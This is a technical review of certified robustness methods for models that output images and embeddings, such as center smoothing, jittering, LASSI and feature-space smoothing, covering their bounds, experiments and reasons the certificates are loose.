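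A center smoothing certificate limits how far the output can move, whereas Krainovic and colleagues try to reduce the worst-case error. This error is the largest squared distance from the true image that an attacker can cause with a perturbation of length ε, averaged over images. By this measure, an output that is stable but wrong counts as a failure.

Their proof covers a simplified problem, removing noise from a signal with a linear method. The possible signals fill a flat subspace with d dimensions inside the much larger space of all images. As d becomes large, the most robust method (among those whose matrix is symmetric) projects the noisy image onto this subspace and then multiplies it by a factor a between 0 and 1. Set the average energy of the signal, its squared length, to 1, and let N be the energy of the measurement noise that falls inside the subspace. The worst-case error is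 then

(εa + √((1 − a)² + Na²))².

The term εa is how far the attacker can move the output, and the square root is the typical error without an attack. A smaller factor limits the attacker but also dims the image.

If N = 0.16 and the perturbation has 30% of the signal's energy, the best factor without an attacker is 0.86, which gives an ordinary error of 0.14 but a worst-case error of 0.71. The most robust factor, 0.66, lowers the worst-case error to 0.63 but raises the ordinary error to 0.19. If the perturbation has as much energy as the signal, the most robust factor is 0, and the method returns a blank image for every input.

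Jittering produces a method of the same form, because projecting and shrinking is also the best way to handle extra training noise. Krainovic and colleagues give a formula for the amount of noise that produces the most robust shrinkage factor. In the example, the added noise needs an energy of 0.36 inside the subspace. For other linear problems, such as sharpening a blurred image, they found that jittering usually performs slightly worse than the best method.

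They then tried jittering on neural networks, which the proof doesn't cover. They trained U-nets, a common type of image network, to remove noise from photographs, sharpen blurred ones, and reconstruct knee scans from a quarter of the usual MRI measurements. To measure the worst-case error, they searched for damaging perturbations by repeatedly adjusting the input. For noise removal, jittering did as well as adversarial training, which trains the network on such perturbations. Jittering took 3.0 hours on a graphics card, the same as ordinary training, while adversarial training took 9.7 hours. For the other two tasks, jittering was better than ordinary training but not as good as adversarial training. It also tended to produce smoother images, which may lose fine detail.

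These U-nets have no certificate for any particular scan, despite the word "provably" in the title. Their measured robustness depends on how well the search for perturbations worked, as with any empirical defense.

### Why a certificate needs so much more noise

Krainovic and colleagues stress that randomized smoothing builds a new model from a fixed one, while jittering changes the training. Smoothing by averaging has no effect on linear methods, because they turn Gaussian noise on the input into Gaussian noise on the output, which averages to zero. They expect averaging to help when the outputs are limited to a fixed range.

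The same is true of the ideal center under Euclidean distance. The noisy outputs form a symmetric Gaussian cloud around the clean output, so the smallest ball that holds half of them is centered on the clean output. Center smoothing would therefore certify the robustness a linear method already has, but not add to it. Its sampled version would do slightly worse than the original method, because it returns one of the noisy outputs.

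Certification also requires much more noise than jittering. Krainovic and colleagues set d to 32,000 for color photographs of 128 by 128 pixels when they compare their theory with the U-nets. With this d, jittering in the example needs a noise level of about 0.003 per coordinate. Certifying the same perturbation at h = 2 requires a noise level of half the perturbation's length, about 0.27, or roughly 80 times as much. The noise inside the subspace would then have about 2,400 times the energy of the signal, and no linear method could recover a recognizable image.

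An attacker can put the whole perturbation in one direction, so the smoothing noise must be comparable to the perturbation in that direction. Nobody knows the direction in advance, so the noise must be equally strong in all 32,000 directions. To keep the energy of the noise inside the subspace below that of the signal, the input radius could be at most about 1% of the signal's length. Real photographs have much more structure than this linear model assumes, so a neural network can tolerate more noise.

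If a network performs poorly on noisy inputs, one remedy is to put a denoising network in front of it. Hadi Salman and colleagues proposed this for classifiers in 2020 and called it denoised smoothing. Center smoothing could do the same with no change to its proof, because the denoiser and the original network together count as one base model.

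## Certificates for embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that a network, called an encoder, computes from an input so that other programs can use the list instead of the input. A good encoder gives similar inputs nearby embeddings. An online shop can then find pictures of the same product by comparing embeddings, and a small classifier can learn a new task from embeddings alone.

A bound on how far an embedding can move is useful for all of these tasks. Suppose the smoothed encoder has a certified output distance of ε₂, and a later program gives the same answer everywhere within a distance r of the clean embedding. If ε₂ is less than r, no perturbation within the input radius can change the final answer. One team can certify the encoder without knowing how others will use it, and each user only has to find r for their own program. *REaaS* (2023), short for "robust encoder as a service",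 applies randomized smoothing only to the user's classifier, adding noise to the embedding instead of the image.

### Faces that differ only in skin tone

Peychev and colleagues combined the two certificates in LASSI ("latent space smoothing for individually fair representations"). They wanted to guarantee that a face classifier gives the same answer for all people who differ only in a chosen attribute, such as skin tone.

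A limit on pixel changes can't capture the similarity between people who differ in skin tone, because a different skin tone changes thousands of pixels by large amounts. Similarity is therefore defined with Glow, a generative model that turns a color portrait of 64 by 64 pixels into 12,288 latent variables and can turn those back into exactly the same portrait. The direction for pale skin, a, is the average latent code of the training portraits labeled as pale minus the average of the rest. If a portrait has latent code z, the portraits of similar people are those that Glow produces from z + t·a, for every t between −1 and 1.

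A second network turns the latent variables into an embedding of 512 numbers. Certifying one portrait then takes four steps:

1. Compute z, and draw 10,000 values of t from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.65.
2. Compute the embedding of z + t·a for each value, find the center as in Smooth, and use another 10,000 values to compute the certified output distance ε₂.
3. Smooth a linear classifier by adding noise to the center's 512 numbers, and compute its certified radius r from 100,000 noisy copies.
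4. Issue a certificate if ε₂ is less than r.

The noise in the first step changes only t, so center smoothing treats the portrait as a single number with an input radius of 1 and h = 1/0.65 ≈ 1.54. The noisy copies of a similar face at t = 0.4 lie on the same line, centered on 0.4 instead of 0, so the usual proof applies. Noise along one line also disturbs the embedding much less than noise in all 12,288 directions would.

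Center smoothing fails with probability 1%, and the classifier's certificate fails with probability 0.1%. Either failure could make the combined certificate wrong, so it holds with probability at least 98.9%. As with center smoothing in general, this figure is safest when applied to one similar face at a time.

Training, not smoothing, makes the embedding insensitive to skin tone. For each training portrait, LASSI samples ten points on the line and penalizes the largest distance between their embeddings and the portrait's own embedding. A separate penalty for wrong answers keeps the embedding useful.

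### How many faces received a certificate

Peychev and colleagues tested LASSI on 312 CelebA portraits, with a classifier that detects smiles, and averaged the results over five training runs. When skin tone varied, LASSI certified 98.0% of the portraits. The same procedure certified 0.6% for a plain model trained without the penalty on distances. LASSI's accuracy was 85.9%, close to the plain model's 86.3%. Adding generated pictures of similar people to the plain model's training data raised the share certified to only 12.2%.

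They also compared each model's answer for the original portrait with its answers at the two ends of the line.

| Attribute that varies | Plain model, certified | Plain model, same answer at the ends | LASSI, certified | LASSI, same answer at the ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin tone | 0.6% | 78.4% | 98.0% | 99.6% |
| Age | 38.2% | 95.3% | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Blond hair | 3.4% | 83.3% | 94.7% | 99.2% |
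| Heavy makeup | 0.4% | 75.8% | 91.3% | 97.9% |
| Skin tone, age and blond hair | 0.0% | 77.9% | 86.5% | 96.9% |

The plain model changes its answer for about a fifth of the portraits when skin tone varies. There is no sign of unfairness for most of the others, yet almost none of them get a certificate. A low certified share therefore doesn't show that a model treats most people unfairly.

The plain model fails because its certified distances are too large, averaging 33.4 for skin tone on validation portraits. The embeddings of two unrelated people are typically only about 32 apart, since each of the 512 numbers has a variance of 1. With 100,000 copies, the classifier's radius can't exceed 3.8 times its noise level, even if every copy gets the same answer. That noise level was 10 for the plain model, so the largest possible radius was 38, and few portraits had a radius close enough to 38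 to cover their certified distance.

LASSI's certified distances are far smaller. In one validation test with a classifier noise level of 0.25, no radius could exceed 0.95, yet 97.1% of the portraits received a certificate. Nearly all of this improvement comes from the training penalty. The best certified share of the validation portraits rose from 13.2% with a penalty weight of 0.001 to 49.5% at 0.01 and 98.1% at 0.05.

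An embedding could achieve such small distances by discarding everything except the smile, which would make it useless for other tasks. To test this, Peychev and colleagues trained an embedding without smile labels and required another network to reconstruct the latent variables from it. They then trained classifiers on it for seven tasks, including detecting lipstick and wavy hair. They certified between 91.2% and 94.0% of the portraits when skin tone varied, so one embedding served several tasks. Larger images were harder to certify, and at 128 by 128 pixels with the same settings, LASSI certified 70.6% of portraits for skin tone and smiling. That result varied a lot between training runs.

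### What counts as a similar face

The guarantee covers only the pictures on Glow's line, and another photograph of a similar person may not lie on it. The line may also change more than skin tone. If pale people in CelebA smile more often than others, the difference between the two averages will include some smiling, and a good smile detector's output should change along the line.

The jump from the plain model's 0.6% to LASSI's 98.0% depends heavily on the direction used to define a similar person. Peychev and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to recognize pale skin from the latent variables, and moved straight across its boundary. This direction may carry over fewer correlated features. The plain model's certified share rose to 34.0%, although the line was nearly as long as before (10 each way instead of 11.5). With a direction designed to remove correlations with smiling, the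 share was 89.0%. LASSI was still better in both cases.

The LASSI paper checks its certificates against real counterparts using computer-generated pictures of solid objects, each available at 15 orientations. The task was to name the object's color. LASSI certified 81.3% of 300 test pictures. The classifier's answer changed across the true orientations for 0.3% of the pictures, and none of those had a certificate. This is encouraging, but faces are much harder to generate than simple shapes.

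Even with a perfect generator, a model can treat each person the same as their generated counterparts and still be unfair in other ways, such as by making more mistakes for one group than for another.

*Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) represents a change to an image, such as a different skin tone, as a movement in the embedding space instead of using a separate image generator. It measures an attribute's strength by the cosine similarity between an embedding and the attribute's vector. The certificate therefore depends on how well movements in the embedding space match real changes to an image.

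### Averaging embeddings for few-shot learning

Many encoders scale every embedding to length 1, so that only its direction matters. These embeddings suit mean smoothing, because no two of them can be more than 2 apart.

*Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning*, by Mikhail Pautov and colleagues, applies smoothing by averaging to classification with only one or five labeled examples per class. The classifier averages the embeddings of each class's examples to get a prototype, then assigns a new image to the class with the nearest prototype. For embeddings of length 1, the smoothed embedding moves by at most √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 times ε₁/σ. This is a linear, slightly weaker version of the general bound for averages.

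If g is the smoothed embedding and c₁ and c₂ are the two nearest prototypes, the distance from g to the boundary between their classes is

(‖g − c₂‖² − ‖g − c₁‖²) / (2‖c₂ − c₁‖).

For prototypes (1, 0) and (0, 1) and an embedding (0.7, 0.2), this is (1.13 − 0.13)/2.83 = 0.35. Dividing by 0.80 gives a certified input radius of 0.44 times the noise level. The paper's formula has the square of ‖c₂ − c₁‖ in the denominator, which would make the radius too large whenever the prototypes are less than 1 apart.

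The exact average isn't available, and sampling error makes its squared distance to a prototype too large on average when estimated from one batch of noisy copies. Pautov and colleagues avoid this bias by taking two independent batches. They subtract the prototype from each batch's average and take the dot product of the two differences. The expected value of this product equals the squared distance. Their procedure keeps sampling until one prototype is clearly the nearest, or abstains after 500,000 samples. It abstained on 1.2% to 3.8% of test images, depending on the data and the confidence level.

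### Image retrieval

An image retrieval system compares a query with a gallery of pictures and returns the one with the nearest embedding. *RetrievalGuard* (Wu, Zhang and Huang, 2022) certifies that the picture returned after a perturbation will still show the right kind of object. It averages the embedding of each picture, including the query, over noise.

Let d be the distance from the query to the nearest wrong picture minus its distance to the nearest right one. If the query's embedding moves by less than d/2, the first distance shrinks by less than d/2 and the second grows by less than d/2, so a right picture is still nearest. The general bound for averages then gives an input radius of

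2σΦ⁻¹(1/2 + d/8)

for embeddings of length at most 1. With d = 0.4, the radius is 0.25σ. Since d can never exceed 2, no query can have a radius above 1.35σ, however clear the match is.

Wu and colleagues show that the bound on how far the average can move is tight, so improving it requires more information about the particular encoder or input.

Sampling error reduces the radius further. The number of coordinates in the embedding has only a logarithmic effect, but the estimates for the query and the gallery pictures all contribute. With 128 coordinates and a failure probability of 1%, the allowance for sampling error reduces d by 0.22 with 10,000 samples and by 0.07 with 100,000. In a test on product photographs, 14% of the correctly matched queries lost their certificates at the smaller sample size, and about 4% did at the larger. The larger size took about three minutes per image on an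 older graphics card.

### Encoders for vision-language models

A vision-language model uses an encoder to turn a picture into embeddings that it can compare with text or pass to a language model. In *Feature-Space Smoothing*, Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026) average this encoder's outputs. Their bound depends on how the encoder behaves around the particular picture, unlike the bounds for few-shot learning and retrieval.

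Let f(x) be the clean embedding, with length 1, and let g(x′) be the average embedding under noise at a perturbed input x′. Each input has a score between 0 and 1, equal to (1 + c)/2, where c is the cosine similarity between its embedding and f(x). Let S be the average score over noisy copies of x. If S is 0.95, the noisy embeddings have an average cosine similarity of 0.90 with f(x).

The proof has three steps:

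1. Salman and colleagues' inequality applies to any score between 0 and 1. At every x′ within the input radius, the average score is therefore at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − ε₁/σ).
2. The cosine similarity of two vectors of length 1 is their dot product, and averaging dot products with f(x) is the same as taking the dot product with the average. So the dot product of g(x′) and f(x) equals twice the average score minus 1.
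3. To turn this dot product into a cosine similarity, we divide by the length of g(x′). An average of vectors of length 1 is never longer than 1, so dividing can't make a positive number smaller.

If Φ⁻¹(S) is greater than ε₁/σ, the cosine similarity between g(x′) and f(x) is therefore at least

2Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − ε₁/σ) − 1.

For S = 0.95 and ε₁/σ = 0.5, this is 2Φ(1.645 − 0.5) − 1 ≈ 0.75, which corresponds to an angle of about 42°. At ε₁/σ = 1, the value falls to 0.48 and the angle grows to 61°.

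Xia and colleagues tested three encoders on 2,500 ImageNet photographs from 50 classes, with 10,000 noisy copies of each photograph. They also added a denoiser before each encoder and a small network after it to correct the embeddings, and trained both on other photographs from the same 50 classes. For a noise level of 0.5, the table shows the share of photographs with a certified cosine similarity above 0.5. The average radius is the average perturbation length up to which this certificate holds.

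| Encoder | Added networks | Certified at ε₁ = 0.25 | Certified at ε₁ = 0.5 | Average radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | no | 2.6% | 0.0% | 0.101 |
| CLIP | yes | 94.3% | 37.2% | 0.455 |
| SigLIP 2 | no | 5.6% | 0.0% | 0.134 |
| SigLIP 2 | yes | 98.1% | 56.4% | 0.514 |
| EVA-CLIP | no | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.009 |
| EVA-CLIP | yes | 74.0% | 22.0% | 0.363 |

Averaging alone gives the encoders almost no protection. Even with the added networks, no certificate for CLIP reaches a perturbation length of 1, although the strongest attack at that length never pushed the similarity below 0.5.

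The certified figures are also slightly optimistic because Xia and colleagues compute the radius from the estimated value of S without allowing for sampling error. A Hoeffding allowance for 10,000 samples and a failure probability of 0.1% would lower S from 0.95 to 0.931 and shorten the radius by about 16%.

### From a similar embedding to the same answer

A cosine similarity of 0.5 between the clean and perturbed embeddings does not by itself determine whether a later task will give the same answer. To certify an answer, Xia and colleagues calculate how similar the two embeddings must be for the same caption to rank first. Suppose a picture has a similarity of 0.30 with the right caption and 0.25 with a wrong one, and the two captions have a similarity of 0.5 with each other. The perturbed embedding may then need a similarity above √(1 − 0.05²) ≈ 0.999 with the clean one, which corresponds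 to an angle of less than 3° between them.

This helps explain why certificates were rarer for captions than for object classes. On 5,000 captioned test photographs from COCO, SigLIP 2 ranked a correct caption first for 67.7% before smoothing and 60.1% with smoothing at a noise level of 0.25. Only 20.6% were both correct and certified at an input radius of 0.25. For ImageNet classes, which are easier to separate, SigLIP 2 was correct and certified for 81.3% of photographs at a radius of 0.5, with a noise level of 0.5. Ordinary randomized smoothing of the classifier scored 80.9%. The embedding certificate therefore did about as well as a method designed only for classification, though only the randomized smoothing figure allowed for sampling error.

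In practice, Xia and colleagues average over only eight noisy copies of each image. This increased the time per image from 0.53 to 0.89 seconds for LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures. Under one strong attack, LLaVA's accuracy at naming objects rose from 3.8% to 87.2%. This result is empirical because the attack, which could change every pixel by 16/255, is too large for the certificate to cover. In a color picture of 224 by 224 pixels, such a change can have a Euclidean length of 24, about fifty times the certified radii. The certificate also covers only the embedding, not the free text that a language model writes from it. Seferis and colleagues certify the final answers, but they have to smooth the whole model.

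### Center or average

The methods certify different things.

| Method | What it bounds | What it assumes about embeddings | Which outputs it compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center smoothing | a chosen distance, separately for each input | nothing about their length | the sampled centers at the clean and perturbed inputs |
| Few-shot method and RetrievalGuard | Euclidean distance, with one bound for all inputs | a limit on their length | the exact averages at the clean and perturbed inputs |
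| Feature-Space Smoothing | cosine similarity, separately for each input | length 1 | the base model's clean embedding and the exact average at the perturbed input |

Comparing with the base model's own clean embedding is useful in practice because the resulting similarity bound already includes the smoothing error. The bound for S = 0.95 is therefore 0.90, not 1, even with no perturbation.

However, a user sees only an estimate of the average, whereas center smoothing certifies the output the user sees. With eight noisy copies and S = 0.95, the estimate can typically be off by about 0.15, for embeddings of length 1.

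Nobody seems to have published measurements of both approaches on the same embeddings. Xia and colleagues discuss center smoothing but compare their method only with randomized smoothing for classifiers and with adversarial training. Kumar and Goldstein compare center smoothing with the worst-case bound for averages, but on reconstructed images.

LASSI's figures allow a rough comparison of the bounds. If every 512-number embedding has length at most √512 ≈ 22.6, the general bound for averages at h = 1.54 is about 25 for every portrait. Center smoothing's certified distance averaged 33.4 for the plain model but was below 0.95 for nearly every portrait with LASSI. Center smoothing can therefore benefit much more than the general bound from training that makes an encoder stable.

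Two artificial examples with embeddings of length 1 show how much depends on how the noise scatters them. In both, S is 0.95 and h is 0.5, so the general bound lets the average move by at most 0.39. Because the average has a length of at least 0.9, its direction can turn by at most 26°.

Suppose that every noisy embedding is 26° from the clean one, in a random direction among hundreds. Any two of them are then about 36° apart. The center that Smooth returns is one of these embeddings, so R is 36° and the certified distance is 108°, about four times the bound for the average. Now suppose that 95% of the noisy embeddings are identical to the clean one and 5% point the opposite way. Center smoothing ignores the 5% and certifies that the output doesn't move, while the bound for the average is still 26°.

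Noise usually scatters an ordinary encoder's embeddings in many directions, so averaging probably gives the tighter certificate for most embeddings of length 1. Center smoothing is better when a few outputs are far from the rest, or when the length of the embeddings can't be bounded.

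## Why the bounds are loose

Suppose a network outputs an exact copy of its input. If an attacker changes a 32×32 color image by a Euclidean distance of ε₁, the output also changes by exactly ε₁. At h = 2 and the default settings, center smoothing certifies a bound of about 118ε₁.

This number is calculated from the formulas rather than measured. The copying network is a useful test because we know how far its output can move, so we can trace the excess in the bound to its causes.

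### Where the 118 comes from

The picture has 3,072 pixel values, and the noise level is ε₁/2, so the noise has a typical length of 27.7ε₁. The noisy copies surround the clean picture x evenly, nearly all of them at about this distance, so the ideal center is x. When the attacker moves x by ε₁, the copies and their center move with it.

The certificate, however, depends on how widely the outputs spread under noise, not on how far the cloud moves. A ball around x needs a radius of 27.71ε₁ to hold half of the outputs before the attack and 27.73ε₁ to hold half of them after it. The attack makes almost no difference, but R is still 27.7ε₁, and the bound of 2R for the ideal center is about 55ε₁. (Computing R from the outputs at x alone raises it to 57ε₁.)

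The sampled version does worse because it returns one of the noisy copies instead of x. Even the best of 10,000 copies lies about 26ε₁ from x. Its noise is nearly perpendicular to the noise in any other copy, so it typically lies about 38ε₁ from the others. Certify uses a quantile of 39.2ε₁ and triples it to get a bound of 118ε₁.

Part of this distance appears between actual outputs, because two runs on the same clean picture return copies with different noise, typically about 37ε₁ apart. An attack adds only about 0.01ε₁ to that distance. The certificate is therefore 118 times the ideal model's movement, but only about three times the distance between two outputs a user would see. Anyone who attacks a center-smoothed model should first measure how much two clean runs differ, or they may mistake sampling noise for the effect of the attack.

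The table repeats the calculation for copying networks of several sizes, all at h = 2.

| Numbers in the input | Movement of the ideal output | 2R, ideal center | Distance between two clean runs | 3R, sampled center |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ε₁ | 2ε₁ | almost 0 | 3.6ε₁ |
| 784 | ε₁ | 28ε₁ | 18ε₁ | 59ε₁ |
| 3,072 | ε₁ | 55ε₁ | 37ε₁ | 118ε₁ |
| 150,528 | ε₁ | 388ε₁ | 272ε₁ | 823ε₁ |

For large inputs, the certificate is about 2.1ε₁ times the square root of the number of input values. Raising h to 2.5, near the largest value Certify allows, lowers the certificate for 3,072 input values only to about 95ε₁.

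### A linear upscaler

The same happens when the output is larger than the input. For example, an upscaler can turn a 64 × 64 pixel color picture into a 256 × 256 one by copying each pixel into a 4 × 4 block. Each input value then appears 16 times in the output, so every Euclidean distance becomes four times as large. An attack of length ε₁ moves the ideal output by up to 4ε₁, but center smoothing certifies about 940ε₁, which is 235 times as much. This ratio depends on the number of input values (12,288) and isn't affected by the extra output values, because they are copies.

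A better upscaler blends neighboring pixels, which smooths out some of the fine noise. With standard bilinear interpolation, a uniform change in brightness still moves the output by 4ε₁, but the ratio falls from 235 to about 150.

For any linear network, the spread depends on the network's response in all directions, while the worst attack uses only the direction of strongest response. The certificate is therefore loosest for networks that respond about equally in many directions. A network that responds in only one direction has a ratio of 3.6, the same as the copying network with one input value.

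### Small perturbations with the same noise

In most of their experiments, Kumar and Goldstein increase the noise level in proportion to the input radius, so their certified distances shrink as the radius does. But a deployed smoothed model has one noise level, and changing it would give a different model. With the noise level fixed, the certified distance does not approach zero as the perturbation shrinks.

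The table shows this for the copying network with 3,072 values. The last column gives a bound for mean smoothing, explained below.

| Input radius | Movement of the ideal output | Certified distance, center | Bound for the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2σ | 2σ | 235σ | 7.3σ |
| σ | σ | 232σ | 1.3σ |
| 0.5σ | 0.5σ | 231σ | 0.53σ |
| 0.1σ | 0.1σ | 230σ | 0.10σ |
| 0 | 0 | 230σ | 0 |

Even for an input radius of zero, the ball has to hold slightly more than half of the outputs. R therefore can't be smaller than the median distance from the center, and it can't be larger than the largest sampled distance, as Schuchardt and colleagues point out. Both distances usually grow with the noise level. In the group's tests on molecules, the average certified distance grew roughly in proportion to the noise level.

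The bound for the sampled center cannot shrink to zero, because two runs on the same clean input produce different centers. The bound for the ideal center also stays above zero, since a tiny perturbation can make that center jump from one ball to another.

An average can't jump as the input changes, because the general bound for outputs of limited size and Zhang and Frank's variance bound both go to zero with the perturbation. Zhang and Frank proved their bound for networks that return one number, but we can apply it to a picture by looking only at the direction in which the average moves. The noisy copies have a variance of σ² in every direction, so the bound is σ√(exp(h²) − 1), however many pixels there are.

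Zhang and Frank's tighter bound also uses the slope G of the smoothed model at x, which is the length of its gradient. If C is the variance of the outputs, the average moves by at most

√(C − σ²G²) · √(exp(h²) − 1 − h²) + ε₁G.

For a linear function, C equals σ²G², so the first term vanishes and the bound is exact. For the copying network, G is 1 in every direction, and the average can move by at most ε₁.

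These bounds are harder to use. For a picture, they require the largest variance across all directions, which is difficult to estimate with thousands of pixels. Zhang and Frank's confidence intervals are also only approximately correct for finite samples.

### A jump of 2R

Some networks reach the ideal center's bound of 2R, so a better proof could not remove the factor of 2. Suppose the outputs are −1, 1 and 3, with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. The balls of radius 1 around 0 and around 2 each hold 70% of the outputs. No smaller ball holds half, so the ideal model may return 0 or 2. For any input radius below 0.52σ, the ball around 0 still holds more than half of the outputs after a perturbation, so R is 1. The output can move by 2R if the model returns 0 at one input and 2 at another.

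A fixed rule for ties, such as always returning the lower center, would prevent this jump, but the center can jump almost as far without a tie. Suppose a network outputs −1 (30% of the time), 1 (30%), 2.98 (19%) and 1,000 (21%). The smallest ball that holds half of the outputs has center 0 and radius 1. A slightly smaller ball, with center 1.99 and radius 0.99, holds only 49%. For some network with these outputs, a perturbation of just 0.025σ raises the smaller ball's share to 50%, and the center moves from 0 to 1.99. The certified distance for this perturbation is 2, so no proof that covers every network can replace the factor of 2 with a noticeably smaller one.

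Certify then multiplies a high quantile by 3, or by 10 for squared distances such as LPIPS. How much using a high quantile loosens the bound depends on the outputs. If they follow a Gaussian distribution along a single direction, raising the share from 50% to 98.5% makes R 3.6 times as large. For the copying network with 3,072 values, the same increase makes R only about 2% larger, so the looseness there comes mainly from the spread.

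### Outputs in several groups

Noise makes some networks switch between several plausible answers. Suppose the outputs form three tight, equally likely groups, each a distance L from the other two. No group holds half of the outputs, so the ball has to reach a second group. The sampled center lies in one of the groups, so R is L and the certified distance is 3L, which is useless because no two outputs are much more than L apart.

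Even when one group holds a majority, R extends into the next group unless that majority is at least the share that Certify requires, which is 98.5% at h = 2.

Figueiredo and colleagues propose certifying a separate region for each group instead of one ball for them all. Their method, clustered smoothing, works as follows:

1. Run the base model on many noisy copies of the input and sort the outputs into clusters with any standard clustering program.
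2. Draw a box around most of the outputs in each cluster, and assign every possible output to its nearest box.
3. In each cluster, discard the extreme values of every coordinate and average the rest.
4. Return one of these averages at random, with a probability equal to its cluster's share of the outputs.

The certificate is a lower bound on the probability that the answer lies in one of the boxes, for any perturbation within the input radius. Figueiredo and colleagues compute it by applying the usual Gaussian bound to the share of outputs in each cluster and each box. A perturbation can also move outputs between clusters, so they search for the worst set of shares that add up to 1.

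The method was tested on recordings from a driving simulator, in which a driver either turns left in front of an oncoming car or waits for it to pass. Each smoothed model's predictions were compared with the base model's noisy predictions using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into another. The average distance was 3.80 for clustered smoothing and 5.18 for the same trimmed average without clusters.

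A car then went ahead whenever a model gave a probability above 95% that the other driver would wait. Both cars went in 2.5% of 200 cases with clustered smoothing, compared with 16.5% with the trimmed average and 7.5% with an ordinary average. This measure doesn't count unnecessary waits, so an overcautious model would also do well.

In a second test, a small drone had to fly through one of two gaps between obstacles. The trimmed average of the two routes led straight into the obstacles. In one set of 100 simulated flights, 41 crashed with the trimmed average, 36 with the original controller and 10 with clustered smoothing. The paper's abstract gives a larger reduction in collisions of 90%. The certificate covers each control decision separately, not the whole flight.

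Clustered smoothing's bound can become looser with more clusters, and its boxes can't separate groups that curve around each other. Its proof also requires the model to use the same regions at every input near x. But the program draws the regions from the outputs at x, and a user who receives an altered input doesn't know x. Center smoothing avoids this problem because it runs the same procedure at every input. Figueiredo and colleagues don't compare the two methods.

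In *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction*, Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2024) use a base model that makes 20 predictions of where a pedestrian will walk, and they certify only the one closest to the path the pedestrian took. At the end of the path, the certified distance was 0.51 meters, compared with 0.99 meters for a model that makes one prediction. But nobody knows which prediction is closest until the pedestrian has moved, so this certificate is useful only for evaluating a model, not for guiding a car as it drives.

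### How certificates compare with attacks

Nobody seems to have published a comparison between center smoothing's certified distances and how far the strongest attacks can move the same smoothed model's output. Such a comparison would show how loose the certificates are in practice, although a large gap could also mean that the attacks were weak.

Zhang and Frank made this comparison for mean smoothing. Their network estimates how far a handwritten digit has been rotated, and they asked how large a perturbation must be to change the estimate by more than 10°. On average, their attack needed a perturbation 3.4 times as long as the certified radius. They left out 18 of the 100 digits because they found no successful attack up to length 5, so the gap across all 100 is probably larger. For two digits the attack succeeded inside the certified radius, which they attribute to sampling error. The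 ratio compares input radii, so it doesn't measure how loose a certified output distance would be.

Attribution maps show how much each pixel contributed to a classifier's answer. Wang and Kong (2024), in *Certified ℓ₂ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions*, consider center smoothing's bound too loose to be meaningful for such maps. They instead propose averaging the maps over noise drawn uniformly from a ball, and they bound the cosine similarity between the averaged maps before and after an attack. In each setting, none of the 200,000 attacked images violated their bound.

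The bound is close to the similarity measured after real attacks, but this was shown only for the 200 images out of 10,000 with the smallest gaps between the two. The formula is also too optimistic, because it assumes that the worst change to a map is perpendicular to it. If a map has length 1 and can change by 0.5, the formula gives a maximum turn of 27°, but a change of the same size that also points slightly backward turns the map by 30°.

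Bahari and colleagues use certified bounds to judge how vulnerable a model is. For one smoothed model, the predicted path collided with another pedestrian in 10.6% of scenes, while the certified region around the path contained another pedestrian in 57% of scenes. They see such large differences as a reason to use certified measures in safety-critical systems. But an attacker may be unable to push the prediction to every point in the region, so some of the difference could come from a loose bound.

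### Reducing the spread

The most direct way to tighten the bounds is to make the base model return similar outputs for all the noisy copies. If a denoiser could reduce the noise in the copying network from 3,072 directions to 30 without affecting the picture, the certified distance would fall from 118ε₁ to about 12ε₁.

Networks trained with noise already do some of this. For color pictures of the same size, Kumar and Goldstein's certificates stayed below 38 at input radii up to 1, compared with 118 for a network that copies its input. Krainovic and colleagues cite earlier work in which smoothing gave classifiers loose bounds because they had not been trained to handle the noise.

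Bahari and colleagues tested a denoiser on their pedestrian model, which they smoothed by taking the median of each coordinate. They put a Wiener filter, a classical method for removing noise from signals, in front of the model. The filter reduced the noise in the recorded paths only moderately, from 0.40 to 0.26 in one test, but the certified distance fell by about a third for the same error at the end of the path.

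| Error at the end of the path | Certified distance, no denoiser | Certified distance, with denoiser |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 m | 1.20 m | 0.78 m |
| 1.3 m | 0.96 m | 0.65 m |
| 1.4 m | 0.80 m | 0.57 m |

The algorithm estimates these distances from 100 noisy copies, without a margin for sampling error. The comparison should still be fair, since both versions have this weakness. A denoiser should help center smoothing for the same reason.

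Giving the network fewer numbers also reduces the spread. If we average each 4-by-4 block of pixels before copying, 192 numbers remain and the certified distance falls to about 29ε₁, but the picture loses its fine detail. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Partition-based Randomized Smoothing* (2024) does something similar for classifiers, using groups of neighboring pixels that look alike instead of square blocks. This improved certified accuracy, but it works only for images that divide into meaningful groups.

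If we know which changes matter, we can tighten the bound by adding noise only in those directions, as LASSI does for skin tone, but the certificate then covers fewer attacks. Bahari and colleagues saw the same trade-off. When they added noise to everyone's path instead of one pedestrian's, the certified distance rose from 0.99 to 1.21 meters.

A different shape of noise can't remove the problem. In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) consider noise that must certify every possible classifier against perturbations of length ε. If x has d coordinates, the average squared length of the noise must be at least

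(ε²d / 800) · (1 − δ)/δ²,

where δ is how far the winning label's share must exceed the runner-up's. Their proof splits the noise into perpendicular directions. In each direction, noise that is too weak would let a classifier distinguish the clean input's noisy copies from the altered input's. Since an attacker can choose any direction, the noise has to be strong in all of them, and the squared lengths add up.

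The argument carries over to center smoothing if we replace δ with the share p that the ball must hold. The constant is small, however, so for 3,072 input values and h = 0.5, the noise must be at least 1.6 times as long as the perturbation, while Gaussian noise is 111 times as long. The theorem therefore allows shorter noise, but its length must still grow with the square root of the number of input values.

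### Choosing a better center

For vectors and images, an algorithm that finds the exact smallest ball would cut the copying network's certificate from 118ε₁ to about 57ε₁. No fast algorithm is known for this, but Smooth could improve the certificate with less computation by adding the average of its sampled outputs to the list of candidate centers. The average of 10,000 noisy copies is almost identical to the clean picture, so Smooth would choose it. The certificate would fall to about 85ε₁, and two clean runs would differ by about 0.4ε₁ instead of 37ε₁. The proof would still hold, because an extra candidate can only make the chosen ball smaller. Nobody appears to have tested this, and it wouldn't help with boxes or other outputs that have no sensible average.

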